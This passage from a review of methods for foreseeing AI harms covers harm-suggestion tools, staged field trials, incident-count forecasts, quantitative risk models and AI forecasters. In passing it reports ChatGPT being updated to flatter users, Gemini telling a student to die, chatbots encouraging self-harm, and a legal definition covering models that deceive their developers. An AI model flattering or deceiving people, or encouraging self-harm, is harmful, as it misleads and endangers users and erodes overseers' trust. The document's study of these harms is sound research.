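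Other tools suggest possible harms for developers to consider. Two of the researchers who had interviewed computer scientists about what keeps them from looking ahead later helped build one. *BLIP* (Pang, Santy and colleagues, 2024) describes a website that collects articles from technology magazines, keeps those about unwanted consequences, and uses a language model to summarise them. Users can browse the summaries by area of life, such as health or politics. For social media, virtual reality and voice assistants, the website kept 2,616 of 42,405 articles.

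*AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that starts with a grid. Each row is a group of people an AI system might affect, and each column is a way the system could go wrong. For hiring software, one cell might combine "applicant" with "wrongly rejects a qualified person". The tool turns each cell into a short story that ends with "you may be harmed because...", and crowd workers (people paid to do small online tasks) and the language model GPT-3 complete the sentence.

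Farsight (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) works inside the software that developers use to write instructions for a language model. It shows news reports about related incidents and suggests uses, affected people and harms. The developer can edit or delete these suggestions.

| Tool | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 9 computer science researchers | Memory, then a web search, then BLIP | 6.1 consequences from memory, 3.9 more from the search and 7.0 more with BLIP |
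| AHA! | 98 crowd workers, and GPT-3 | Each source alone and both together | For hiring, 11.1 kinds of harm per affected group from crowd workers, 10.9 from GPT-3 and 13.6 from both |
| Farsight | 42 Google employees | A written guide to finding harms | About 4 more harms with Farsight, but no clear difference in how likely or severe they seemed |

All three tools helped people produce longer lists, but some of the comparisons are less impressive than they look. Participants always used BLIP last, when they had already listed the obvious consequences but had also had some practice, and they spent longer on it. Per minute, they added 0.67 consequences with BLIP, 0.47 with a web search and 0.81 from memory, so BLIP seems most useful once people have run out of ideas. Its content had already appeared in print, so it can teach a researcher what other people know but is less likely to reveal a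 harm that nobody has noticed.

In a second trial of BLIP, six doctoral students looked for consequences of their own projects. All six agreed that BLIP would be useful to others in their field, but only three said they would use it for future projects.

With AHA!, the combined list contained twice as many answers as either source alone, so it would probably have been more varied even if GPT-3 had produced the same kinds of answers as the crowd workers. Only 7% of the 4,113 answers were meaningless or didn't describe a harm. But the answers covered just five imaginary AI systems, with more than 800 answers for each. At a minute per answer, a developer would need almost 14 hours to read the list for one system. Buçinca and colleagues interviewed nine professionals, who found harms they thought they would have missed but warned that the tool replaces the work of imagining harms with the work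 of reviewing them.

Farsight had the most careful trial. Participants first listed harms from an email summariser without help. Wang and colleagues then randomly gave them Farsight, a simpler version of it or the written guide, and asked them to list harms from software that detects toxic text. Finally, participants listed harms from an article summariser, again without help. On average, they listed 2.4 more harms in the last task than in the first if they had used Farsight, 3.0 more if they had used the simpler version and 0.1 fewer if they had used the guide. These changes are better evidence than the number of harms people listed while using Farsight, when they could simply accept its suggestions. Most participants had started by thinking about how the software could fail, but after using Farsight, more of them started with who would use the software and why. The last task came immediately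 afterwards, so the trial doesn't show whether the habit lasts.

The ratings of quality tell us very little. Seven people, including four of the researchers, rated 989 harms without knowing which tool had produced them, with three people rating each harm. Their agreement, measured by a statistic called kappa, was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. If kappa is roughly the reliability r of a single rater, the average of three raters has a reliability of

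3r / (1 + 2r),

which is 0.33 for likelihood and 0.23 for severity. At least two thirds of the variation in the scores would then come from disagreement between raters. With ratings this noisy, Farsight's extra harms could have been noticeably better or worse than the others without anyone detecting it.

Some participants also used Farsight to assess a mathematics tutor. One suggestion was that pupils without the tutor might feel left behind, which some participants considered important and others didn't count as a harm of the product. Another was that scammers might use the tutor to explain complicated investments to their victims. Some participants found this suggestion useful and others found it unrealistic. A few people became anxious because they could now see many harms but didn't know how to prevent them.

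### Stories by members of the public

Developers may also miss harms because they don't know how other people live. Kimon Kieslich, Nicholas Diakopoulos and Natali Helberger tried to address this by asking people to write short stories about the future. In *Anticipating Impacts* (2024), 119 news readers, technology developers and content producers wrote about how generative AI might harm the news environment. The researchers sorted the stories by theme, compared what the groups expected and examined their ideas for preventing the harms. In *My Future with My Chatbot* (2024), 106 Americans wrote about good or bad effects of personal chatbots and explained why those effects mattered to them.

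To write a story, people have to decide who uses a system, what that person wants from it and what happens next. A parent writing about the algebra chatbot might describe a boy who used to ask his older sister for help and now hardly talks to her in the evenings. The chatbot's makers probably wouldn't think of that. But people also borrow from films and the news, so a common theme may be better evidence of what they have watched or read than of what will happen.

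Neither project compared stories with a simpler method, so the benefit may come from asking a wider range of people rather than from having them write stories. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning some participants to write a story and others to write a list. They would also need to turn the stories into forecasts, because a vivid story can make an unlikely harm seem probable.

### Matching a product to past incidents

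Past failures of similar products can also suggest what might go wrong with a new one. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a system that compares a new product with 2,034 recorded AI incidents. The user describes the product, and GPT-4o labels it on eight features, such as the type of technology, the area of use and the intended users. The system then scores each incident by how many features match, with some features weighted more heavily, and how similar the descriptions are. It shows the five highest-scoring incidents, along with a story of how something similar could happen with the new product, risk ratings and possible precautions.

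For an email marketing tool, RiskLens selected an incident in which researchers used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. A simpler method that compared only the descriptions selected an incident in which Amazon's Alexa suggested a dangerous physical challenge to a user.

GPT-4o rated RiskLens's choice above the simpler method's in 212 of 246 comparisons, or 86%. But Tang and colleagues had also trained RiskLens on GPT-4o's relevance ratings, so GPT-4o was not an independent judge. One of the researchers compared 50 of the pairs and agreed with GPT-4o on 86%, which is reassuring, though a judge from outside the project would have been better. RiskLens also won 85% of comparisons on products from the twenty months after its training data ended. Its rankings therefore don't seem to become outdated quickly, but nobody checked whether those products later had similar incidents.

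Tang and colleagues also asked 21 people with experience of AI to plan a risk assessment, use RiskLens and then revise their plans. Participants rated the revised plans higher on all 11 measures, but the study had no control group, and people might well have preferred their second attempt even without RiskLens. Their comments usefully led to 13 new features, such as vulnerable groups, existing safeguards and the country where people would use the product.

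RiskLens can only suggest harms that have some precedent, and a close match doesn't show that the harm is likely. Estimating a base rate would also require counting similar products that caused no known harm. Tang and colleagues' data include 10,443 products, so linking each incident to the product involved might make such an estimate possible.

### Staged field tests

A field test can reveal effects that nobody imagined, because testers watch what real users do. In May 2026, AI safety experts from companies, governments and universities met in Singapore to agree on research priorities. One priority was to study AI's effects on mental health in real-world trials and release products gradually, as with new drugs.

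A new drug usually goes first to a few dozen volunteers, then to a few hundred patients, and then to a larger group in a randomised comparison. After approval, regulators keep collecting reports of side effects. A similar plan for the algebra chatbot might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Stage | Pupils | What testers look for | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 for two weeks, with a teacher present | Wrong or upsetting replies | Any reply that could put a pupil in danger |
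| 2 | 500 for a term | Copying, late-night use, pupils who stop asking teachers for help | More than 5% of pupils use it after midnight every week |
| 3 | 10,000 for a year, in 100 schools, half of which get the chatbot by lottery | Exam marks and persistence without the chatbot | The weakest pupils fall at least five marks behind those in the other schools |
| 4 | Every school that buys it | Rare harms and unexpected uses | Ten confirmed reports of serious harm |

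The company should set the reasons for stopping before each stage begins, since it may otherwise be tempted to explain bad results away.

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, reports a field experiment that found a side effect of this kind. Almost 1,000 Turkish secondary school pupils practised mathematics with one of two chatbots based on GPT-4, or with no chatbot. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without one, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without a chatbot. A version that gave hints designed by teachers improved practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the damage to exam results. Laboratory tests of the chatbots' mathematics wouldn't have revealed this side effect, because the harm was to pupils' learning.

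Field tests can also catch effects that depend on other people's reactions, such as teachers setting different homework. They are much worse at finding rare harms. If none of n users suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. With no cases among 500 pupils, the rate could be as high as 0.6%, or 6,000 cases per million pupils. With no cases among the 5,000 pupils who use the chatbot in the third stage, it could still be 600 per million.

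Trials can't show effects that appear only when a product is widespread. Testing a chatbot in fifty schools wouldn't noticeably reduce the demand for private tutors, for example. Criminals who want to misuse a system also won't volunteer for a trial. Chatbots change more often than drugs do, and each major update could behave differently enough to need a new test.

Testers can also overlook a harm that is already present if they measure the wrong things or dismiss bad signs. Before OpenAI released the update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, it tried the update on a small number of them, and they seemed to like it. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but that it had no specific test for flattery before release.

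Staged tests ease the evidence dilemma by producing evidence before most people use a product, but they also make people who would benefit from it wait. A year's delay is a loss for a chatbot that might help weak pupils, so the length of a trial should depend on how serious and reversible the possible harms are.

### Checking predictions against later harms

Most trials of these methods either count the harms people list or ask someone to rate them. *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies*, for example, assesses language models' descriptions of harms for coherence, structure, relevance and plausibility, but a harm can score well on all four without ever happening.

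Counting harms also rewards long lists. Suppose a product has eight side effects. One team lists 10 possible effects, of which four happen, so it predicted half of the side effects and 40% of its predictions were right. Another lists 40, of which six happen, so it predicted 75% of the side effects but only 15% of its predictions were right. Which team did better depends on how much work it takes to investigate a false alarm, but a trial that only counts listed effects would score the second team four times as high.

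Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, come closer to checking predictions. Companies listed on American stock exchanges must tell investors about important risks, including those from AI. Allmendinger and colleagues sorted AI incidents and the companies' warnings into the same 24 types. In 45% of the 1,901 incidents for which the company had published reports both before and after, it had already disclosed a risk of the same type.

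The companies' warnings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to democratic debate. For example, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had disclosed the type of risk involved when the Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search algorithm reduced visits to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%.

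Companies may have foreseen some harms to society and left them out, because they have to disclose only what matters to investors. But the 45% may overstate companies' foresight, because almost half of the valid matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. Allmendinger and colleagues cite evidence of a similar problem in cybersecurity. After American regulators issued guidance in 2011, companies began disclosing cybersecurity risks regardless of how exposed they were, and their warnings became less useful for predicting breaches. The comparison also starts with incidents, so it doesn't show how many of the disclosed risks never led to harm.

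A trial of foresight could start with 60 AI products a few months from release. For each product, one group of four people would predict side effects in whatever way they liked, a second would use a tool such as Farsight and a third would use STPA. Each group would have two days to list up to 15 side effects, giving the people affected, a minimum size, a deadline, a probability and a resolution criterion for each. The instructions to the language model in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) illustrate the precision needed by recommending "Misclassifies resumes from non-English names as lower quality" over "Creates bias in the system".

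An independent organisation would keep the lists secret. Two years later, investigators who hadn't seen them would look for side effects of each product in complaints, user surveys and interviews with people such as nurses or teachers. They would then open the lists and check for any predicted effects they hadn't already looked for. They could calculate the share of side effects that each method had predicted, the share of its predictions that came true and its average Brier score.

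If the developers saw the lists, they might make changes that stop some of the predictions from coming true. Keeping the lists secret avoids this, but it would be unethical to hide a credible warning of serious harm. The organisers could pass such warnings on, record what the developers change in response, and analyse those predictions separately.

Testing the methods on old products would be faster, but a language model's training data may already describe what went wrong with them, so researchers would have to use models trained before each product's release. The full trial would be expensive, since the predictions alone would take 1,440 working days (60 products × 3 groups × 4 people × 2 days).

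Researchers could start with less effort by checking the 989 harms predicted in the Farsight trial, because email and article summarisers are now common. One participant predicted that inaccurate summaries might harm journalists' reputations. The three raters scored the likelihood of this as 1, 3 and 4 on a four-point scale. In December 2024, the BBC complained that Apple's AI had summarised one of its news alerts as saying, falsely, that a murder suspect had shot himself. Apple suspended its summaries of news alerts the following month. This prediction was picked because it came true, so it can't show on its own whether Farsight works.

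## Numerical forecasts of harm

A team that uses Farsight or STPA gets a list of possible harms. But a bank deciding how much to spend on fraud protection also needs to know how likely each harm is and how much it would cost. Forecasters can ask experts for these numbers, extend the trend in reported incidents, or break a harm into steps and estimate each one. Some now also ask AI systems for forecasts.

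### Expert forecasts of disasters

LEAP's organisers asked their panel about risk in its ninth round, between 19 May and 10 June 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and members of the public gave 35%.

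Experts and superforecasters also estimated when such an event would happen, assuming it happened at all. Both groups gave a 50% chance that it would happen by 2035 and a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031. Combined with the experts' 62% chance that it would happen at all, this implies a chance of about 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031. These figures are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

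Forecasters most often expected the event to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. People may find it hard to agree afterwards that AI was the cause. If a power grid fails after engineers install software that an AI partly wrote, investigators could reasonably blame the AI, the engineers or whoever skipped the tests.

Precise wording can also exclude events that many people would count. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models.

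The panel also considered a much larger disaster, in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Experts estimated its probability separately under "slow" progress, where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and "rapid" progress, where it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
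|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A median can hide a lot of disagreement. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people because they disagreed about AI. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. If five panelists answered 0.1%, 0.1%, 2%, 20% and 20%, their median would be 2% and their average 8.4%. A government's choice between the two could easily determine whether an expensive precaution looks worthwhile.

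LEAP fixes the size of the disaster in its questions and asks only for a probability, which separates how likely a disaster is from how bad it would be. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated the probability and severity of 24 risks separately. Both approaches avoid the ambiguity of asking researchers how "concerned" they are.

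### Why the gap is not the effect of speed

The experts' 2% and 10% don't necessarily mean that rapid progress itself makes a catastrophe five times as likely, because the worlds in which AI progresses rapidly probably differ from the others in many ways. For example, governments in those worlds may have weaker rules, which could make both rapid progress and a catastrophe more likely.

Suppose 80% of the rapid worlds and 20% of the slow ones have weak rules, and that the risks are as follows. All the numbers are invented.

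| | Risk if progress is rapid | Risk if progress is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Weak rules | 12% | 6% |
| Strict rules | 2% | 1% |

The average risk is 0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 2% = 10% in the rapid worlds and 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 1% = 2% in the slow worlds. These averages match the experts' medians. Under either set of rules, rapid progress only doubles the risk. The rest of the fivefold gap arises because strict rules are less common in the rapid worlds. A government that slowed AI down without making its rules stricter would therefore only halve the risk.

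The gap in risk between the slow and rapid scenarios could also understate the danger of speed, if companies progress rapidly because their systems turn out to be easy to control. The Forecasting Research Institute writes that the scenarios let it "partially identify" the added risk, but also that moving from the slow world to the rapid one implies a five-fold increase in risk. The five-fold figure is accurate as a comparison of the two worlds, but not as an estimate of the effect of speed alone.

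The panel's forecasts of cybercrime show the same problem. Victims reported nearly $21 billion of losses to the FBI in 2025. These are the median expert's forecasts:

| AI progress by 2030 | Losses in 2026 | In 2028 | In 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| Rapid | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

The forecasts for 2026 already differ by $6 billion between the two scenarios, although more than a third of the year had passed when the survey began. Most of the progress that separates the scenarios would come after 2026, so it can't cause fraud in that year. Experts may have treated rapid progress by 2030 as a sign that AI was already helping criminals more than they had thought.

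Even the forecast for rapid progress is below the recent trend. Reported losses doubled from $10.3 billion in 2022, growing about 27% a year. Another six years at that rate would bring them to about $87 billion in 2031, whereas the forecast of $70 billion requires growth of only 22% a year. The experts may be right that growth will slow as banks improve their defences. But forecasters greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue for 2025, so their financial forecasts may generally be too low.

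Forecasts like these will be hard to check. Nobody will know until the end of 2030 whether progress was slow, rapid or something in between. At most one of the two scenarios will have happened by then, so at most one row of the table can be scored, and the gap between the rows never can be.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025), a forum post about an earlier round, objects that even the slow scenario assumes very fast progress. If so, the 2% doesn't describe a world in which AI stalls. The post also points out that panelists were asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match, but *Introducing LEAP* presented the average answers as probabilities, 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. An expert who expects 23% of a divided panel to choose "rapid" needn't think there is a 23% chance of rapid progress.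 The difference affects any estimate of overall risk, which has to weight the 2% and the 10% by the chance of each scenario.

Organisers could better isolate the effect of speed by specifying more conditions. For example, they could ask for the risk if progress is rapid and developers must pass an outside safety test before each release, and then for the risk if progress is rapid and no such test is required. But each added condition makes the question longer and the scenario less likely, so organisers could score even fewer forecasts.

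### Extending the count of incidents

Expert forecasts of rare disasters have no base rate behind them, but smaller harms from AI happen often enough to be counted. In January 2026, a team from a forecasting hackathon published a statistical model which projects that the number of new incidents in the AI Incident Database each year will be 6 to 11 times higher by 2030.

The team used Poisson regression, a standard method for counts of events. In simplified form, the expected number of incidents λ in year t is

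log λ = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − 2021),

where the last term lets growth speed up after 2021, when the count began to climb. After that year, the expected number is multiplied by the same factor, e^(b + c), every year. A second model divides the total between types of harm, and the team expects malicious use, misinformation and system failures to grow fastest.

A Poisson model assumes that incidents are independent, which makes the count very predictable. If the expected number is 400, the actual number will usually be within about 20 (√400) of it. Real incidents cluster because one faulty product or scandal can produce dozens of reports. The team therefore ran the model many times with slightly different assumptions to get a wider range.

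They also tested the model on past data by training it on earlier years, having it predict three years ahead for 2022 to 2024, and comparing it with a simple rule that the recent average would continue. The model didn't beat the rule every year, but it did much better in 2024, when incidents surged. That is encouraging, but three years is a small test, and a model that assumes growth will beat a flat average in any year when the count jumps. They then used the errors from this test to adjust the model's ranges, so the same test can't show that the ranges are right.

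The latest counts fit the projection. Stanford University's AI Index gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, an increase of 55%. The projected 6- to 11-fold increase from 2025 to 2030 would require growth of 43% to 62% a year. But the team had partial data for 2025 when they built the model, so the agreement isn't independent evidence. The 2026 count will be a better test. The projection implies about 520 to 585 incidents that year and about 2,200 to 4,000 in 2030.

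The team also assumes that new laws won't change the count and that growth will continue at this pace, although AI use must level off eventually.

### Recorded incidents and actual harm

The team acknowledge that they are forecasting recorded incidents rather than harm. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that a raw count mixes how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm, and how likely someone is to report the harm. As a formula,

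recorded incidents = use × harm per use × share reported.

Suppose people use chatbots twice as much, each conversation is half as likely to cause harm, and journalists report three times as large a share of the harm. Recorded incidents would then triple (2 × 0.5 × 3), although the amount of harm stayed the same. Recorded incidents can also fall without any drop in harm if journalists lose interest in a common type of incident and stop writing about it.

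The number of incidents in a database depends on what counts as one. Mengesha and colleagues looked for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm among American users, or failed to discourage it. Using a language model to search the AI Incident Database, they found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Both entries for 2024 described individual suicides. The 12 for 2025 included six individual cases, three reports of safety tests, and three entries that each covered many conversations, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. If each conversation is counted separately, the total for 2025 was between 10,014 and 110,025. The increase from 2024 was therefore sixfold by entries but more than 5,000-fold by conversations, and much of the larger figure may only reflect what OpenAI chose to publish that year.

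Mengesha and colleagues recommend estimating use and harm separately, then asking whether harm per use is rising. This requires good data. Suppose an analyst estimates that a harm doubled in a year, and each year's estimate has a 95% chance of being within a factor of three of the truth. If the errors are lognormal and independent, the logarithm of the increase has a standard deviation of √2 × ln 3 / 1.96 ≈ 0.79, so there is about a 19% chance that the harm actually fell. Mengesha and colleagues advise analysts to give no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

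Databases and laws also define incidents differently. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) that the AI Incident Database includes near misses, while the EU's definition of a "serious incident" covers only harm that has happened. California's definition includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, even if nobody is hurt. A forecast of "AI incidents" could come true under one definition and fail under another. If more governments make companies report incidents, the count will probably jump for that reason alone.

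News reports also tend to miss slow or widespread harms, such as the pupils' loss of persistence in the algebra chatbot example. Results from a regular survey of users would be a much better target for forecasts of these harms. Incident counts are more useful for planning the response to incidents, including how many investigators a regulator will need.

### Breaking a harm into steps

To work out which precaution would help a school or a bank most, forecasters need a model of how the harm happens. LEAP's probabilities and trends in incidents are not enough. Engineers have long built such models for nuclear plants and aircraft, and regulators can set a numerical limit on a risk only if someone can estimate it. American aviation rules, for example, require that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

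Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, adapt the approach to AI for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. They first choose a scenario and divide it into parts that an expert can estimate. They estimate the risk without AI, then estimate how much AI changes each part, and finally combine the parts. For a deliberate attack, the expected loss per year is

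loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

An attack often has several steps that must all succeed, so its chance of success is the product of the steps' probabilities. If two independent routes to the same goal have probabilities p₁ and p₂ of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), and each further route adds another such factor to the product.

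As an example with invented numbers, suppose criminals break into schools' computers, lock the files and demand money. They can get in by tricking an employee or exploiting a flaw in the software.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts per group each year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance of tricking an employee | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of getting in through a flaw | 10% | 15% |
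| Chance of getting in either way | 28% | 40.5% |
| Chance of locking the files once inside | 25% | 30% |
| Damage per successful attack | £500,000 | £600,000 |
| Expected loss per year | £35 million | £131 million |

AI almost quadruples the expected loss, although no single estimate doubles. The number of attempts rises from 1,000 to 1,800, the overall chance of success rises from 7% to about 12%, and each successful attempt does a little more damage. A test that measured only how well AI writes deceptive emails would miss most of the increase.

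Schools can also use the model to compare precautions. Training that cut the chance of tricking an employee from 30% to 15% would reduce the loss with AI only to about £90 million, because criminals could still get in through software flaws. Good backups that cut the damage per attack to £200,000 would reduce the loss to about £44 million.

In practice, experts give ranges rather than single numbers, and a computer repeatedly draws values from those ranges to produce a range for the total. Ranges matter because costs are often lopsided. If an attack would most likely cause £500,000 of damage but could cause anywhere from £100,000 to £3 million, the formula that Murray and colleagues use gives an average of (0.1 + 4 × 0.5 + 3) / 6 = £0.85 million, well above the most likely value.

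The hardest part is estimating how AI changes each number. Murray and colleagues order a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and ask experts how likely criminals would be to complete a particular step of the attack if they had an AI that could reliably do every task up to a given one. The experts answer separately, discuss their reasons and then revise their answers. Researchers can then convert a new AI's benchmark score into an estimate of the loss without asking the experts again. They can do the same with a predicted score, which turns a forecast of capability into a forecast of harm.

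### How far to trust a risk model

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. The best AI at the time increased the expected harm in seven of them. The study found no consistent pattern in whether AI helped skilled or unskilled attackers more.

Nine human experts estimated AI's effect for only one of the nine risk models. For the others, the team used language models playing different cybersecurity experts. On the one risk model that both groups assessed, the language models gave similar probabilities to the humans but were more certain, and they expected smaller increases in quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage. Nobody knows which group was more accurate. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures to make decisions yet.

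Researchers have tried to check parts of the method. In one experiment, they changed three of the 12 probabilities in a model, along with the reasons for them, before sending it to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. This suggests that a reviewer can catch clearly wrong estimates, but the experiment had only one reviewer, and estimates can look sensible and still be wrong.

If a model predicts ten times as much damage and reported losses hardly change, something is wrong with the model. One model by Murray and colleagues could be tested this way. It predicts many more ransomware attacks per criminal group once AI can do every task in a benchmark called BountyBench. Security companies should be able to see an increase of that size, but it would be hard to attribute to AI because attackers' tools and habits keep changing for other reasons.

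*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that trials of how much AI helps people, along with better tests of AI models, should gradually replace some of the expert judgment. Meanwhile, experts can at least use a risk model to find exactly where they disagree, a benefit that *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) also describes. For example, two people who dispute whether AI makes schools "much less safe" may find that they disagree only about the number of criminal groups.

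Several simplifications probably make the estimates too low. The ranges describe uncertainty about the average attack, so they give too little weight to rare, extremely damaging ones. The models also treat the number of attackers and their chance of success as unrelated, although more criminals will try if attacks succeed more often. Finally, there were 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and method, too many for any team to model, so the team chose scenarios partly by what had been common in the past.

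The models also leave out any route to harm that nobody listed. Statisticians can allow for such routes with a "leak" term, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. In the school example, suppose criminals can also get in through a supplier's account, with a 5% chance without AI and 20% with it. The expected loss with AI would then be £170 million instead of £131 million, and nobody could detect the error from the original model alone.

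The method suits harms that happen in a clear sequence, especially when someone intends them. Murray and colleagues don't claim that it works for bias or labour market disruption. It would be at least as hard to use for dependence on chatbots, where there is no single moment of success and users' habits and the product change each other. For many side effects, there is still no tested way to estimate how much harm a capability would cause.

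### AI systems as forecasters

Human experts are slow and expensive. Murray and colleagues found that one risk model could take them up to a month of part-time work. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked a commercial AI forecaster whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It gave a 7% chance, citing 212 sources, and took five minutes and cost $8. Another company's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. If AI forecasts are good, researchers could use them on thousands of questions about harm. The trial of foresight methods proposed earlier covers 60 products with up to 15 side effects each, so it would need up to 900 forecasts for each method, or about $7,200 at $8 each.

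Much of the evidence on how well AI systems forecast comes from ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Half of its questions come from regularly updated data, such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and similar websites. In autumn 2025, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters were still ahead by 0.017 on the Brier score and that the trend pointed to parity in November 2026. Parity seems to have come sooner. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from the company Cassi AI, did slightly better than the superforecasters on the market questions.

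"Statistically indistinguishable" means only that the data can't rule out equal accuracy. The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, on different questions, so the comparison depends on adjusting for how hard the questions were. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that they worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters do better in teams. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the Forecasting Research Institute also warns that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. The institute plans to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

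A bigger problem for anyone interested in harm is that forecasters can see the market's price for each market question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analysed 423,396 forecasts to measure how much they added to that price. On ForecastBench's scale, where always saying 50% scores 50 and higher is better, repeating the price would score about 71. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6. Of the 527 entries tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none clearly beat it after correcting for the number of tests.

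ForecastBench also tests some language models with and without the market price. They scored about 68 with it and 51.5 without it, hardly better than always forecasting 50%. These models lacked the research tools that Cassi's system has, so the best systems' scores would probably fall less without the price. Still, few questions about the side effects of AI have a market price to start from.

Metaculus has found AI systems further behind human forecasters. Its team of professionals beat a team of the best bots in each of four quarterly contests between mid-2024 and mid-2025, and by more in the last two than in the first two. In May 2026, ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Gemini were close to the average of all Metaculus users but well below the professionals. Alexander estimates that systems built specially for forecasting were closer, perhaps six months from parity. One of them came third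 in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, behind two humans, but was 40th partway through the summer tournament.

These results don't necessarily conflict. The four contests are older, Metaculus uses a team of professionals rather than individuals, and its tournaments have only about fifty questions each, so luck matters a lot. The evidence suggests the best AI systems are now close to good human forecasters on short-term questions and may soon pass them.

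Good results on forecasting tests don't show that AI systems can forecast harm well, because almost all the test questions resolve within months and concern familiar events, such as elections and interest rates. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that there is much less evidence about how well they forecast long-term, society-wide or very unusual events. Human superforecasters also had an excellent record on ordinary questions, but they badly underestimated AI progress. Agreement between several AI systems is weak evidence that a forecast is right, because they draw on many of the same sources.

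AI forecasters are likely to help most where a harm is measured regularly, such as the fraud losses that victims report each year. They could also estimate the separate steps of a risk model, as SaferAI's team tried. A sensible test would be to have them answer hundreds of questions about small harms that resolve within a year, without a market price to go on, and compare their forecasts with those of people and of simple trends.

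### Harms nobody has asked about

Even an accurate forecaster has to be asked about a harm before it can forecast it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most organisations don't even list the ways people might misuse their systems. AI can suggest questions, as Farsight does, and some AI forecasters already break a question into smaller ones. But suggestions based on what people have written are least likely to cover effects that nobody has described.

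It is still possible to estimate how often surprises will come without knowing what they will be. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out a method for this while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and biologists now use it to estimate how many species they have yet to find. If investigators sort n incidents into kinds, and f of those kinds have occurred exactly once, then the chance that the next incident is of a new kind is roughly

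f / n.

In a record of 500 incidents where 40 kinds have occurred only once, the chance that the next incident is of a new kind is about 8%. A regulator that expects 1,000 incidents next year could plan for several dozen that don't fit any existing category, though the number would be below 80 if some of the new kinds repeat. Risk modellers could use a similar figure for the leak term, which covers causes of harm missing from the model, instead of setting it to zero.

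The estimate depends on how finely the investigators categorise incidents. It also assumes that future incidents will resemble a random draw from the same mix as past ones, which is doubtful when companies keep releasing new kinds of AI. Sidhu and colleagues note that categories based on the technology of a few years ago would now put most incidents under "other". A sudden rise in that share would be a useful warning that the old forecasts no longer covered current harms, but it would come only after the new harm had begun, and only if people recognised and reported it.

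## Forecasts of safety progress and of benefits

A regulator planning for new harms also needs to know how quickly AI systems are becoming safer and how much good they will do. Forecasters predict capability by extending past trends, but few measures of safety or benefit are good enough yet for this method.

### What a safety indicator needs

A usable indicator of safety progress needs a stable measure, a long enough trend and some independence from general capability.

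Keeping a safety measure stable over time is difficult because developers may train a system on material similar to a fixed test. But if the algebra chatbot's makers write new messages from distressed pupils each year, a fall in harmful replies from 4% to 2% may only mean that the new messages were easier. The makers could check by running the old and new tests on the same version of the chatbot.

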